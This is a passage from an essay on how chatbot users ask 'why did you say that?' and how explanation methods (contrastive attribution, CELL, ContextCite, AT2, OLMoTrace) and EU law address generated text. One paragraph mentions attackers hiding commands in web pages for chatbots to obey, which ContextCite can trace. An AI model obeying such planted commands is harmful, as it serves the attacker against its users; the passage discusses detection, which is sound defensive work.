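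But asking "why did you say 11195?" is a real request for information, not just a polite formula. The Perdix user read the answers, disputed them and asked more precisely where the number came from. This suggests the user thought the chatbot might have information about how it had produced the number. That belief can be reasonable, because some software can report which document it took a figure from, and a user can't easily tell from the chat window whether a particular chatbot can. A user can also ask a machine for information about itself without believing that it has reasons in the way a person does.

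Experience with computers seems to affect how people react to nonsensical replies, but the evidence is mixed. Ammari and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of these reactions by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. People who had a background in computer science, or who often used language models, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. This suggests that people become less likely to look for motives as they learn more. Yet the Perdix user knew the technical term for the error and still asked the chatbot to confirm it.

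The transcripts can't show what the Perdix user believed, and Erdal had no way to contact the people in the sample. In an experiment, researchers could show people the same strange sentences, after telling half of them that the chatbot generates its answer to "Why did you say that?" one token at a time, just as it generated the sentence itself. If those people asked the question much less often, belief would be an important reason for asking. If they asked just as often, habit would be the more likely explanation.

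## How explanation needs in conversation differ from those in classification

People also ask "why?" about classifiers, which assign each case one of a fixed list of labels, and many methods for explaining AI were designed for them. A loan applicant rejected by a classifier and a user puzzled by a chatbot may both ask "why?", but the applicant's question is much better defined.

### A refused loan

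Suppose a lender's program gives each applicant a score and approves everyone who reaches 60:

$$S = 40 + I - 1.5D - 5M$$

Here $I$ is yearly income in thousands, $D$ is debt in thousands and $M$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with an income of 30, debts of 10 and two missed payments scores 45, so the program refuses the loan.

Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" clearly means "Why was I refused rather than approved?" The implied alternative, approval, is called the question's foil. An explanation can list the features that lowered the score, here the debts (15 points) and the missed payments (10 points). It can also identify a change that would reverse the result. Paying off the debts would do this by raising the score to exactly 60, but a clean payment record alone would raise it only to 55, which is not enough.

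If a real lender uses a neural network, these figures are much harder to work out because the features interact. But the question is still clear, because the applicant and the lender agree on what happened and what the alternative was.

The same is true when a classifier sorts text. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) discusses a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and that labels the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" positive. One explanation is that "best" and "unpredictable" are the most important words. Another is that changing them to "worst" and "predictable" gives a valid negative example. Users can also change the foil by asking about another label, for instance which words count most towards "negative". Feldhus and colleagues call most text classification "trivial" to explain, and recommend generated text as a subject for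 future research.

### An odd sentence

The user who read that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator has no list of labels to choose a foil from. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but a great many would have been good answers to a question about keeping a loaf fresh.

The user might want to know why the chatbot wrote "faster" and not "slower", why it mentioned refrigerators when they only asked how to store the loaf, or why it made such a surprising claim without any caution. Chemistry explains why "faster" is correct, but not why the reply mentioned refrigerators.

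These questions are about units of different sizes. "Faster" is a single word, the lack of caution is a feature of the sentence, and the choice to mention refrigerators concerns the whole reply. Asking "Why this sentence and not any other?" avoids having to choose a foil, but it doesn't help much, because almost any particular sentence is improbable under the model.

| | Refused loan | Bread sentence |
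|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Two | Practically unlimited |
| Foil | Approval | Several, usually unstated |
| Unit to explain | The decision | A word, a sentence or the whole reply |
| Acceptable outputs | One, under the lender's rules | Many, in many wordings |
| Same request again | Same result, if the program and data are unchanged | Possibly a different reply |
| What could change the output | The features in the application | Any of the text in the context, or chance |
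| What the answer is for | Improving the application or contesting the refusal | Deciding whether to believe the sentence and what to do |

The contrast isn't absolute. A loan applicant may want to know why they were refused when a colleague with the same salary was approved. And a chatbot chooses each token from a fixed list, so "Why 'faster' and not 'slower'?" has the same form as the question about the loan. But someone first has to choose which word to ask about and which alternative to compare it with.

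Some chatbots have a classifier behind them, so a chat window doesn't make the difference either. In *ChatrEx*, Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana designed explanations for a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets. This kind of chatbot compares a request with a list of predefined tasks and gives each task a confidence score. If every score is too low, the request fails, and the user can open an explanation that shows the closest tasks with match percentages. Fourteen people tried two versions of this design and consistently ranked them above a chatbot that highlighted keywords and one that gave no explanation. The users typed ordinary sentences, but the software could show alternatives because its designers had listed them in advance.

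People who work with classifiers often want a conversation too. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation software on models for tasks such as diagnosis and loan approval. Of the 26, 25 disliked being unable to converse with the explanations. Many imagined asking a model about a decision as they would ask a colleague. Users in both settings therefore want to ask follow-up questions, and chatbots differ mainly in their open-ended output.

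### Guessing the foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "Because that's where the money is." The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) use this story in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* to introduce an experiment on how people infer an unstated foil, the alternative that a why-question implies.

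The researchers wrote five short scenes with three variations each. In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. About 50 participants chose which of three alternatives, or foils, the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size read the same scenes. The first said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second said which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third said what could have happened instead.

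Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best. Across the 45 options, they correlated with the foils at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. In one variation, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room better than the window. Readers might at first expect Frank to do something, but once they know that Sally opened the window, the natural alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

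This suggests that the foil for the bread sentence is what the user thinks the reply could have contained instead. For someone who believes cold keeps bread fresh, that is probably "slower". A baker would more likely wonder why the chatbot didn't recommend a bread bin.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, 50 times per scene. For each model, the table shows the number of scenes, out of 15, in which its most frequent foil was also the most frequent among people.

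| Model | Scenes matching people's choice |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 |

Picking foils at random would give about five matches, and the two stronger models did much better. But their foils were only loosely connected to their own judgements of what could have happened instead. Those judgements accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in GPT-5.2's foils and 31 per cent in Llama's, compared with 67 per cent for people. A second analysis found no reliable connection for any of the four models.

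The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, the experiment gave the models three foils to choose from, which a chatbot doesn't get. The scenes were about people's actions, not sentences the models had written.

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves. A speaker can sometimes indicate it by stressing one word of a question, but plain typed text has no stress. Typing "Why faster and not slower?" takes only a moment longer than typing "Why?", and it makes an answer about the wrong contrast less likely.

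### Six readings of one question

Even with a clear foil, a user who asks "Why did you say that?" may want any of at least six kinds of answer. Suppose a supermarket runs the chatbot and requests surprising tips in its system prompt. The percentages in the table are invented.

| What the user wants | A good answer about the bread sentence |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Starch recrystallises faster at refrigerator temperature, which makes the crumb firm. Keep a slice in each place for a day and compare them. |
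| Meaning | "Stale" here means firm and dry. Mould is a separate problem, and cold does slow it down. |
| Source | The software looked up this page of a baking guide, which makes the same claim. (Or: the software looked nothing up, so there is no page to show.) |
| Mechanism | Without the request for surprising tips, the probability of "faster" at that point would have been 20 per cent and not 60. |
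| Responsibility | The supermarket chose the chatbot and wrote its instructions, and it answers for the advice. |
| Remedy | Keep the loaf in a closed bag on the counter for two days, and freeze whatever will be left after that. |

The evidence justifies the claim, and the mechanism explains what caused the sentence. A source can be part of either. If the software looked up the baking guide before the model wrote the reply, the guide was part of the model's input and may have helped cause the sentence. A guide that someone finds afterwards can only support the claim.

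The user may only need an explanation of what the sentence means. Many people who object to the bread sentence are probably thinking of mould, and they can keep believing that cold prevents it.

Responsibility depends on who published the chatbot, what they promised and what the law requires of them, so no measurement of the network can establish it. Remedies concern the future, so a user can often get one without learning anything about the past.

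Real users move between these readings. For example, the user who disputed the number of the asteroid Perdix asked first about the mechanism and later about the source.

For the loan, one fact can answer several of these questions at once. The applicant's debts are evidence that the application fell short of the lender's standard, they are part of what caused the refusal, and paying them off is the remedy. This works because the program calculates the standard that the lender applies. A chatbot doesn't calculate staling, so the evidence for its sentence and the mechanism that produced it can be unrelated. The two can also differ in a classifier. If a credit model lowers a score because of the applicant's postcode, the postcode is a cause of the refusal but may be a poor reason for it.

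### A question bank for predictions

Designers of AI products often start from a list of questions that users might ask. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) made an influential list by taking the available techniques for explaining opaque models and working out which questions each could answer. They then added three categories of a more descriptive kind, for a total of nine.

| Category | What the user wants to know |
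|---|---|
| Input | What data the developers trained the model on |
| Output | What the system produces |
| Performance | How well it works |
| How | How the model works overall |
| Why | Why this case got this prediction |
| Why not | Why it did not get a different one |
| What if | What would happen if the case changed |
| How to be that | What must change to get a different prediction |
| How to still be this | What can change without altering the prediction |

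The loan applicant could use almost all of these. In particular, the advice to pay off the debts answers a "how to be that" question.

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 people at IBM who designed AI products, mainly for analysis and decision support. The interviews produced 170 questions from users, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46, such as "what is the summary of the article?", because they didn't apply to AI products in general. They used the remaining 24 to add five more forms of question to the list.

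Setting aside a request for a summary made sense for a study of predictive systems, but chatbot users normally ask questions about content, and they ask them in the same place as questions about the system. "Why does bread go stale?" and "Why did you say that bread goes stale?" differ by only a few words, but the first is about bread and the second is partly about the chatbot.

The question bank has other gaps when applied to chat. "Why not" and "how to be that" assume that the user can name another output. The "input" category covers where the training data came from, not which document supports a particular sentence. None of the nine categories covers who is responsible for an output, and the list doesn't help a designer decide whether a question concerns a word, a sentence or a whole reply. These are limits of scope, and Liao and colleagues did not claim the list was complete.

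The interviews are still useful for thinking about chatbots because they show that people often want a reason to help them decide what to do next. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Users can't do anything about a delay caused by weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. Another designer reported that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around the decision.

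Later work still focused on the system. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into a design procedure and demonstrated it on predictions of adverse events in healthcare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the types of question that explanations address: how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else.

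Another approach is to let people write their own questions. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. People most often asked for details of how the robot carried out the task (21.4 per cent of questions). They also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. The highest-rated questions were about how the robot would cope with difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct.

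Few of the scenes included a failure, so participants had little reason to ask about one. The result may not apply to chatbots, but it raises the question of how anyone checks this kind of claim before a user reads it, which the bread sentence could also raise.

### What people ask for and what helps them

The best evidence about chatbots comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 308 US adults to answer eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a reply from "Theta", described to them as a prototype similar to ChatGPT with internet access. The researchers had actually prepared the replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine that uses language models.

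Half of the replies were wrong. Some contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants gave their own answer and could write Theta a follow-up question, but they never got a reply.

The researchers analysed 200 of these follow-up questions. Most of them (61 per cent) simply asked for more about the topic.

| Request | Share of follow-up questions | Number out of 200 |
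|---|---|---|
| Sources | 17.5% | 35 |
| An explanation of the answer | 5.5% | 11 |
| An explanation of how the model reached the answer | 3.5% | 7 |

The lack of sources in many replies does not seem to explain why people asked for sources three times as often as they asked for explanations. About 62 per cent of all follow-up questions came after a reply without sources, while 70 per cent came after a reply without an explanation, so people had slightly more opportunities to ask for an explanation.

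Seven questions are too few for a precise estimate. If the 200 were independent, the true share of requests for the mechanism could be between about 1.5 and 7 per cent. These replies contained no odd mentions of goblins or stray Thai characters, and users may ask about the mechanism more often when a reply looks broken than when it might just be wrong.

The experiment also measured how each addition affected people's judgement. The percentages in the next table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

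| Reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with Theta's wrong answers when they came without explanations or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of an earlier group answered correctly. Explanations raised agreement further, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it by ten percentage points when Theta was wrong.

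Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. About two thirds or more of participants asked one after a bare answer, but only 28 per cent did after an answer with an explanation, with almost no difference between right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well the explained replies justified their answers, and the average was 5.5 out of 7 for both right and wrong ones. When the reply gave only sources, 47 per cent asked a follow-up question after a wrong answer and 34 per cent after a right one, so at least some people seem to have noticed a problem.

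Kim and colleagues got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. It usually produced a convincing case, but three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. Participants still agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83 per cent of those with a consistent one, so some people evidently noticed the contradictions.

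Sources helped overall, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain part of the difference. The links were real and mostly relevant, whereas invented or irrelevant ones could make a false answer look more credible.

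People's requests were therefore a better guide to their needs than their ratings. They rated explanations above sources as a justification, but an explanation alone made them more likely to accept an error.

This doesn't mean that chatbots should give sources and nothing else. Let $p$ be the share of replies that are right. If people kept behaving as they did in the experiment, both additions together would lead to more right answers than sources alone when

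$$0.799p + 0.231(1-p) > 0.734p + 0.318(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 0.57. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten is well above that level, but a user who asks "Why?" has usually picked out a sentence that looks odd. The relevant figure is therefore the chatbot's accuracy on sentences that surprise people, which may be much lower than its general accuracy.

Users may rarely ask for the mechanism behind a chatbot's reply because they think the reply already describes it. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its replies included a more or less faithful description of how it had reached its answers, often because the replies went step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

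The explanation people need also depends on their role. OpenAI's engineers had to trace the mechanism behind the goblins to get rid of them, while someone with a loaf of bread mostly needs to know whether the chatbot's claim is true.

### Where the law requires reasons

European Union law also treats a decision about a person differently from a chatbot's sentence. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application, only in limited circumstances. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

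The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in the check. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the same kind of explanation as telling the loan applicant to pay off the debts.

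Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027. Because the article only covers decisions that rely on such systems, it may have little practical effect before then.

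Neither law gives users a general right to know why a chatbot wrote a sentence. When a sentence contains false information about a person, complaints rely on other parts of the GDPR. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and it didn't properly answer a request for the person's data. The complaint is based on the duty to keep personal data accurate and the right of access to it.

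In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. noyb asked for the defamatory output to be deleted and for a fine. By then the Austrian complaint had passed to Ireland's data protection authority, which said that month that it was still handling the case.

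Of the six readings, these complaints mainly concern source and remedy. The right of access includes any available information about where personal data came from, if the person didn't supply it. A full account of the mechanism might help an authority judge whether OpenAI could have prevented the error, but Holmen doesn't need one to show that the statement is false. None of these rights help the user with the bread sentence, because it contains no personal data.

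### A chatbot that denies a benefit

Some chatbot sentences look much like a classifier's decisions. Suppose a city council's chatbot answers questions about help with rent. A user mentions savings of 12,000 euros, and the chatbot replies, "You do not qualify, because your savings are above 10,000 euros." The foil is clear: the user could have qualified. It is also clear that savings of 10,000 euros or less would change the answer.

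How far we can explain this sentence in the same way as the refused loan depends on the software behind it. The chatbot may pass the user's details to a program that applies the council's rules, and use the language model only to put the result into words. In that case, the rule about savings settled the answer, and the council can show the user the relevant line.

If the language model produced the verdict itself, it wrote "You do not qualify" first and the reason afterwards. The limit of 10,000 euros may be correct, out of date or invented. The user can test whether the limit decided the answer by asking again with savings of 9,000 euros. If the chatbot still writes that they don't qualify, the limit probably didn't decide it.

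One extra reply proves little, however, because sampling can change the answer. If the model denies the benefit in 90 per cent of its replies to the same question, two people in identical circumstances will get opposite answers 18 per cent of the time. A claimant therefore has reason to ask whether trying again would produce the same answer, which the loan applicant would not normally need to ask.

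Most urgently, the user needs to know whether the sentence is a formal decision or only information. After that, they need a link to the current rule, the name of the office responsible and instructions for making a claim anyway. How the chatbot produced the sentence matters more to the council, which has to find out whether the chatbot has turned other people away by mistake.

The legal position depends on the same distinction. If the council treats the reply as a refusal, the user probably has the same rights as the loan applicant. If the reply is only information, there may be no decision to explain, although a user who believes it may never apply and so lose as much money as one who was refused.

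In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant could make a similar argument if council staff relied on the chatbot's replies, but the argument is weaker if only the claimant relied on them. The council can avoid much of the problem by having the chatbot show the rule and a link to the application form, and leaving decisions to the office that handles claims.

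## Methods that explain a generated sentence from outside

A council can investigate why its chatbot turned someone away without asking the chatbot. It can run the model again with part of the input changed, search the text the model was trained on, or examine the numbers inside the network. Researchers have developed methods for all three, which they use to look for the causes of a response rather than a justification for it.

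An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Feldhus and colleagues warn that people can trust a convincing explanation in ordinary language more than they should. Researchers usually check faithfulness by experiment. If an explanation names a word as the cause, deleting that word should change the output.

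### Scoring the words of a message

An early method for conversation is LERG, which Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, designed to find out which words of a message influenced which words of the reply. It needs the message, the reply and a model that reports probabilities. The software deletes random words from the message many times. For each message word $x_i$ and reply word $y_j$, it then averages this difference:

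$$\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \text{ with } x_i,\ y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\ y_{<j})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is what remains of the message after the deletions, without $x_i$, and $y_{<j}$ is the reply up to that point.

Logarithms make the scores of different reply words comparable. Suppose deleting "bread" lowers the probability of "stale" in the reply from 0.01 to 0.001, and the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.45. The difference in probability is larger for "the", even though "stale" has become ten times less likely. With logarithms, "stale" scores 2.3 and "the" only 0.1. The scores for all pairs of words add up to roughly the amount by which the whole message raised the log-probability of the reply.

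Tuan and colleagues report that LERG improved on older methods by 4.4 to 12.8 per cent. This range fits only one of LERG's two versions, the one based on Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. They compared that version with a simplified form of ordinary Shapley values on two small chat models trained on everyday conversations.

| Test | Gain of the Shapley version |
|---|---|
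| Delete the top-scoring words: does the reply become harder to predict? | 12.8% |
| Keep only the top-scoring words: is the reply still easy to predict? | 5.1% |
| Show people the top 20% of words: can they pick the real reply from four? | 4.4% |

In the last test, people were right 56.0 per cent of the time with LERG, 53.7 per cent with the simplified Shapley values and 36 per cent with randomly chosen words. The other version of LERG builds on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. This version beat LIME by 2.2 and 3.4 per cent on the two automatic tests.

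In the second test, the models sometimes gave the reply a higher probability when they saw only the selected words than when they saw the whole message. Some of the other words must therefore have made the reply less likely, and a list of the top words leaves them out.

Tuan and colleagues applied LERG to replies that people had written in the training conversations, because replies sampled at random from a model contain errors that build up from word to word. However, a user who asks about a strange sentence wants those errors explained. The same calculation can be run on a model's own reply, but the reported gains don't show how well it would explain one.

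### One word rather than another

A score for "faster" in the bread sentence combines several influences. Some words in the context make an adverb likely, some make staling a likely topic, and others favour "faster" over "slower". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these influences by asking why a model predicted one token instead of another.

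GPT-2 continued the unfinished question "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard attribution gave the most credit to "from". That is accurate, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit too. When researchers asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the method picked out "dog". When they asked why it preferred "barking" to "walking", the method picked out "stop".

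In an invented example, a coding assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to adopt a playful persona. The assistant has written "The crash comes from a small", and the next token is "goblin".

| Next token | With the persona line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| goblin | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| bug | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| gremlin | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

To see what the line does to the choice between "goblin" and "bug", we compare the odds with and without it:

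$$\frac{0.04 / 0.40}{0.001 / 0.45} = 45$$

The persona line raises the odds of "goblin" over "bug" 45-fold, though the probability of "bug" barely changes. The odds of "goblin" over "gremlin" are 2 to 1 with or without the line. The line is therefore a good answer to "Why 'goblin' and not 'bug'?" but doesn't help answer "Why 'goblin' and not 'gremlin'?"

Yin and Neubig's erasure method makes the same comparison for every token in the input. If $q$ is the model's score for a token, $x$ the full input and $x_{\neg i}$ the input with token $i$ blanked out, the contrastive score is

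$$\left[q(\text{goblin} \mid x) - q(\text{goblin} \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(\text{bug} \mid x) - q(\text{bug} \mid x_{\neg i})\right]$$

The score depends on the choice of $q$. If $q$ is the logit, erasing the whole persona line gives a score of 3.81 (the natural logarithm of 45), and nearly all of it comes from the change in "goblin". If $q$ is the probability, the score is 0.039 + 0.05 = 0.089, and more than half of it comes from the small change in "bug". For a rare word, logits show what happened much better.

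Even with the persona line, "goblin" had only a 1 in 25 chance, so luck is still part of the explanation. We also can't tell from these numbers why a request for playfulness makes goblins more likely. OpenAI had to investigate its training rewards to find that out.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which sentence is grammatical, so a good explanation should give it a high score. Contrastive explanations did this better than ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random scores. But the test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word. If the model used a different clue, a faithful explanation would fail the test.

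The researchers also asked ten machine learning graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability, and collected about 800 guesses for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 preferred the wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
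| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Making an explanation contrastive added only about one and a half percentage points. Yin and Neubig report that this gain is statistically significant after allowing for differences between participants and between word pairs. The last column comes closest to the situation of someone with a strange sentence, and there people did little better than chance.

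A contrastive question needs a foil, but as Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024) point out in *generAItor*, chat windows usually don't show any alternatives. Their software displays a tree of possible continuations with their probabilities. It uses beam search, which extends several promising beginnings at once and keeps the most probable. A user could see that "bug" was ten times as likely as "goblin" and click on the alternative to see how the sentence would have continued. The tree helps people find a precise question, but it doesn't identify a cause.

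*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applied contrastive explanation to speech translation software. English "curious" can become "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian, depending on gender. A contrastive explanation covers only the parts of the recording that favoured the feminine ending over the masculine, rather than everything that led to the word.

### Editing the message until the reply changes

Contrasting single tokens doesn't help a user whose foil is a different kind of reply, such as one that contradicts the bread sentence in any wording. CELL, a method that Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, developed at IBM, lets the user describe the alternative with a score. The score might measure how strongly a new reply contradicts the original, or how much less helpful it is. CELL then looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that pushes the score past a threshold:

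1. Split the prompt into pieces of one to three words.
2. Hide a piece and have a second language model fill the gap.
3. Send the edited prompt to the chatbot and score its new reply against the old one.
4. Stop if the score is high enough. Otherwise, continue from the most promising edits until the budget of calls to the chatbot runs out.

The result is a second prompt with its reply. In one example, a chatbot gave an uninformative answer when asked about the worst part of its job, but answered properly when asked about the most important part. From this, the user can see which wording made a difference and how they might get a better reply, but not why "worst" had that effect.

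Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 short prompts about moral questions, using two Llama models. For 88 to 95 per cent of the prompts, CELL found an edit that led to a less helpful reply, and for 58 to 79 per cent it found one that led to a contradictory reply. The edits changed between 16 and 32 per cent of the words on average. In a twenty-word question, that is about three to six words, so the user may still not know which of them mattered.

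Another experiment compared CELL with a simpler approach: asking a language model to edit the prompt to get a contradictory reply. This worked for 12 to 15 per cent of prompts, while CELL worked for 75 to 85 per cent. Other language models did all the judging, including whether one reply contradicted another. The paper did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

Random sampling can also mislead CELL. Suppose the chatbot contradicts its original answer in 10 per cent of its replies to the very same prompt. If CELL tries twenty edits that have no effect at all, the chance that at least one appears to change the answer is

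$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

CELL's rate of contradictions rose from 75 per cent at a temperature of 0.25 to 85 per cent at 1.25, as we would expect if some of the contradictions were random. Resampling both prompts would help here too.

### Finding the passage behind a statement

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and the supermarket's chatbot may have read a baking guide before it wrote about bread. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that finds the parts of such a text that led the model to make a particular statement.

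The ContextCite paper distinguishes finding the passages that led a model to write a statement from finding passages that support it. Suppose a model is given a guide that says bread goes mouldy faster on the counter, misreads it, and writes that bread goes stale faster there. No passage supports that statement, but ContextCite should still point to the sentence about mould, because removing it would make the statement less likely.

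The method treats each sentence of the context as a possible source. It removes a random half or so of the sentences, computes the probability of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. Next, it fits a linear formula that predicts the log odds of the statement from the sentences that were present:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

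Each $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure favours formulas with mostly zero weights, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two main sources among 98 sentences, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

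Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores in two ways. They remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability of the statement falls, and they remove random groups of sentences to see whether the scores predict which removals lower it most. With 32 runs per statement, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on question answering and news summaries. An alternative based on the model's attention weights did nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other.

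These checks can't distinguish a case where the model needs both of two pages from one where either page is enough. As with gates A and B, the formula gives the two pages equal weight in both cases. The second check, scored on all four combinations of the pages, also gives the same rank correlation, 0.82. An operator who removed one page to get rid of a false statement could therefore find that the statement was still there.

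Attackers sometimes hide commands in a web page, hoping that a chatbot will read and obey them. In tests with such commands, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. An altered system prompt is a similar case, and a company could test its own instructions the same way.

If a model relied only on what it learned in training, removing sentences from the context should make little difference, and ContextCite should attribute the statement to none of them. However, ContextCite holds the earlier part of the reply fixed while it tests a statement. If a page about refrigerators led the chatbot to mention refrigerators, and that mention led to the claim about staling, the scores for the claim won't show the page's indirect influence.

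*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, the successor to ContextCite, which needs much less computation. AT2 returns to attention weights, but learns which attention heads are useful for attribution. For an answer about a kicker's shortest field goal, for example, one head concentrated on the distances of his kicks, while others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. AT2 scores each passage by adding up its attention weights, with each head's contribution multiplied by a learned coefficient.

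AT2 learns the coefficients from removal experiments on a set of training examples, and can then attribute a new reply without further removals. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it is about as reliable as methods that repeat the experiments for every reply, and several times more efficient. Many recent models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and AT2 can also identify which sentences of that reasoning influenced the answer, although it doesn't explain where those sentences came from.

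Both methods need probabilities, and AT2 also needs the attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) addresses models that reveal only their replies. To check which sentences of a prompt mattered, it runs the model twice, once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. A second model judges how strongly each new reply implies the original statement. If the judge gives 0.9 with the selected sentences and 0.2 without them, the gap is 0.7. A gap near zero means the selected sentences did no better than the others.

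### Searching the training text

When nothing in the context accounts for the bread sentence, the next place to look is the training text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data of its OLMo models (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The tool finds stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the data, keeps the longer and more distinctive ones, and retrieves documents that contain them. It then ranks these documents by how closely they resemble the whole exchange. This takes a few seconds, even though the data contain trillions of tokens.

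Because the search looks for exact copies, anyone can confirm that a match is real. But a match doesn't show that the passage caused the sentence, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The words "goes stale faster in the refrigerator" could match a page that calls the claim a myth. The model may also have learned the claim from many pages that word it differently, which a search for exact wording would miss.

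Developers could test whether a training passage affected a sentence by training the model again without that passage, but this would take far too much computation to do for one sentence. Influence functions instead use the trained weights to estimate how the sentence's probability would change if the passage had counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). A high influence score is better evidence of a cause than a matching phrase, but it comes from a calculation that relies on several approximations, not from an experiment.

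A user can't apply either method to a chatbot whose training data are secret. Searching the public web is a poor substitute, because a page that makes the same claim today may never have been in the training data.

### Following a token through the network

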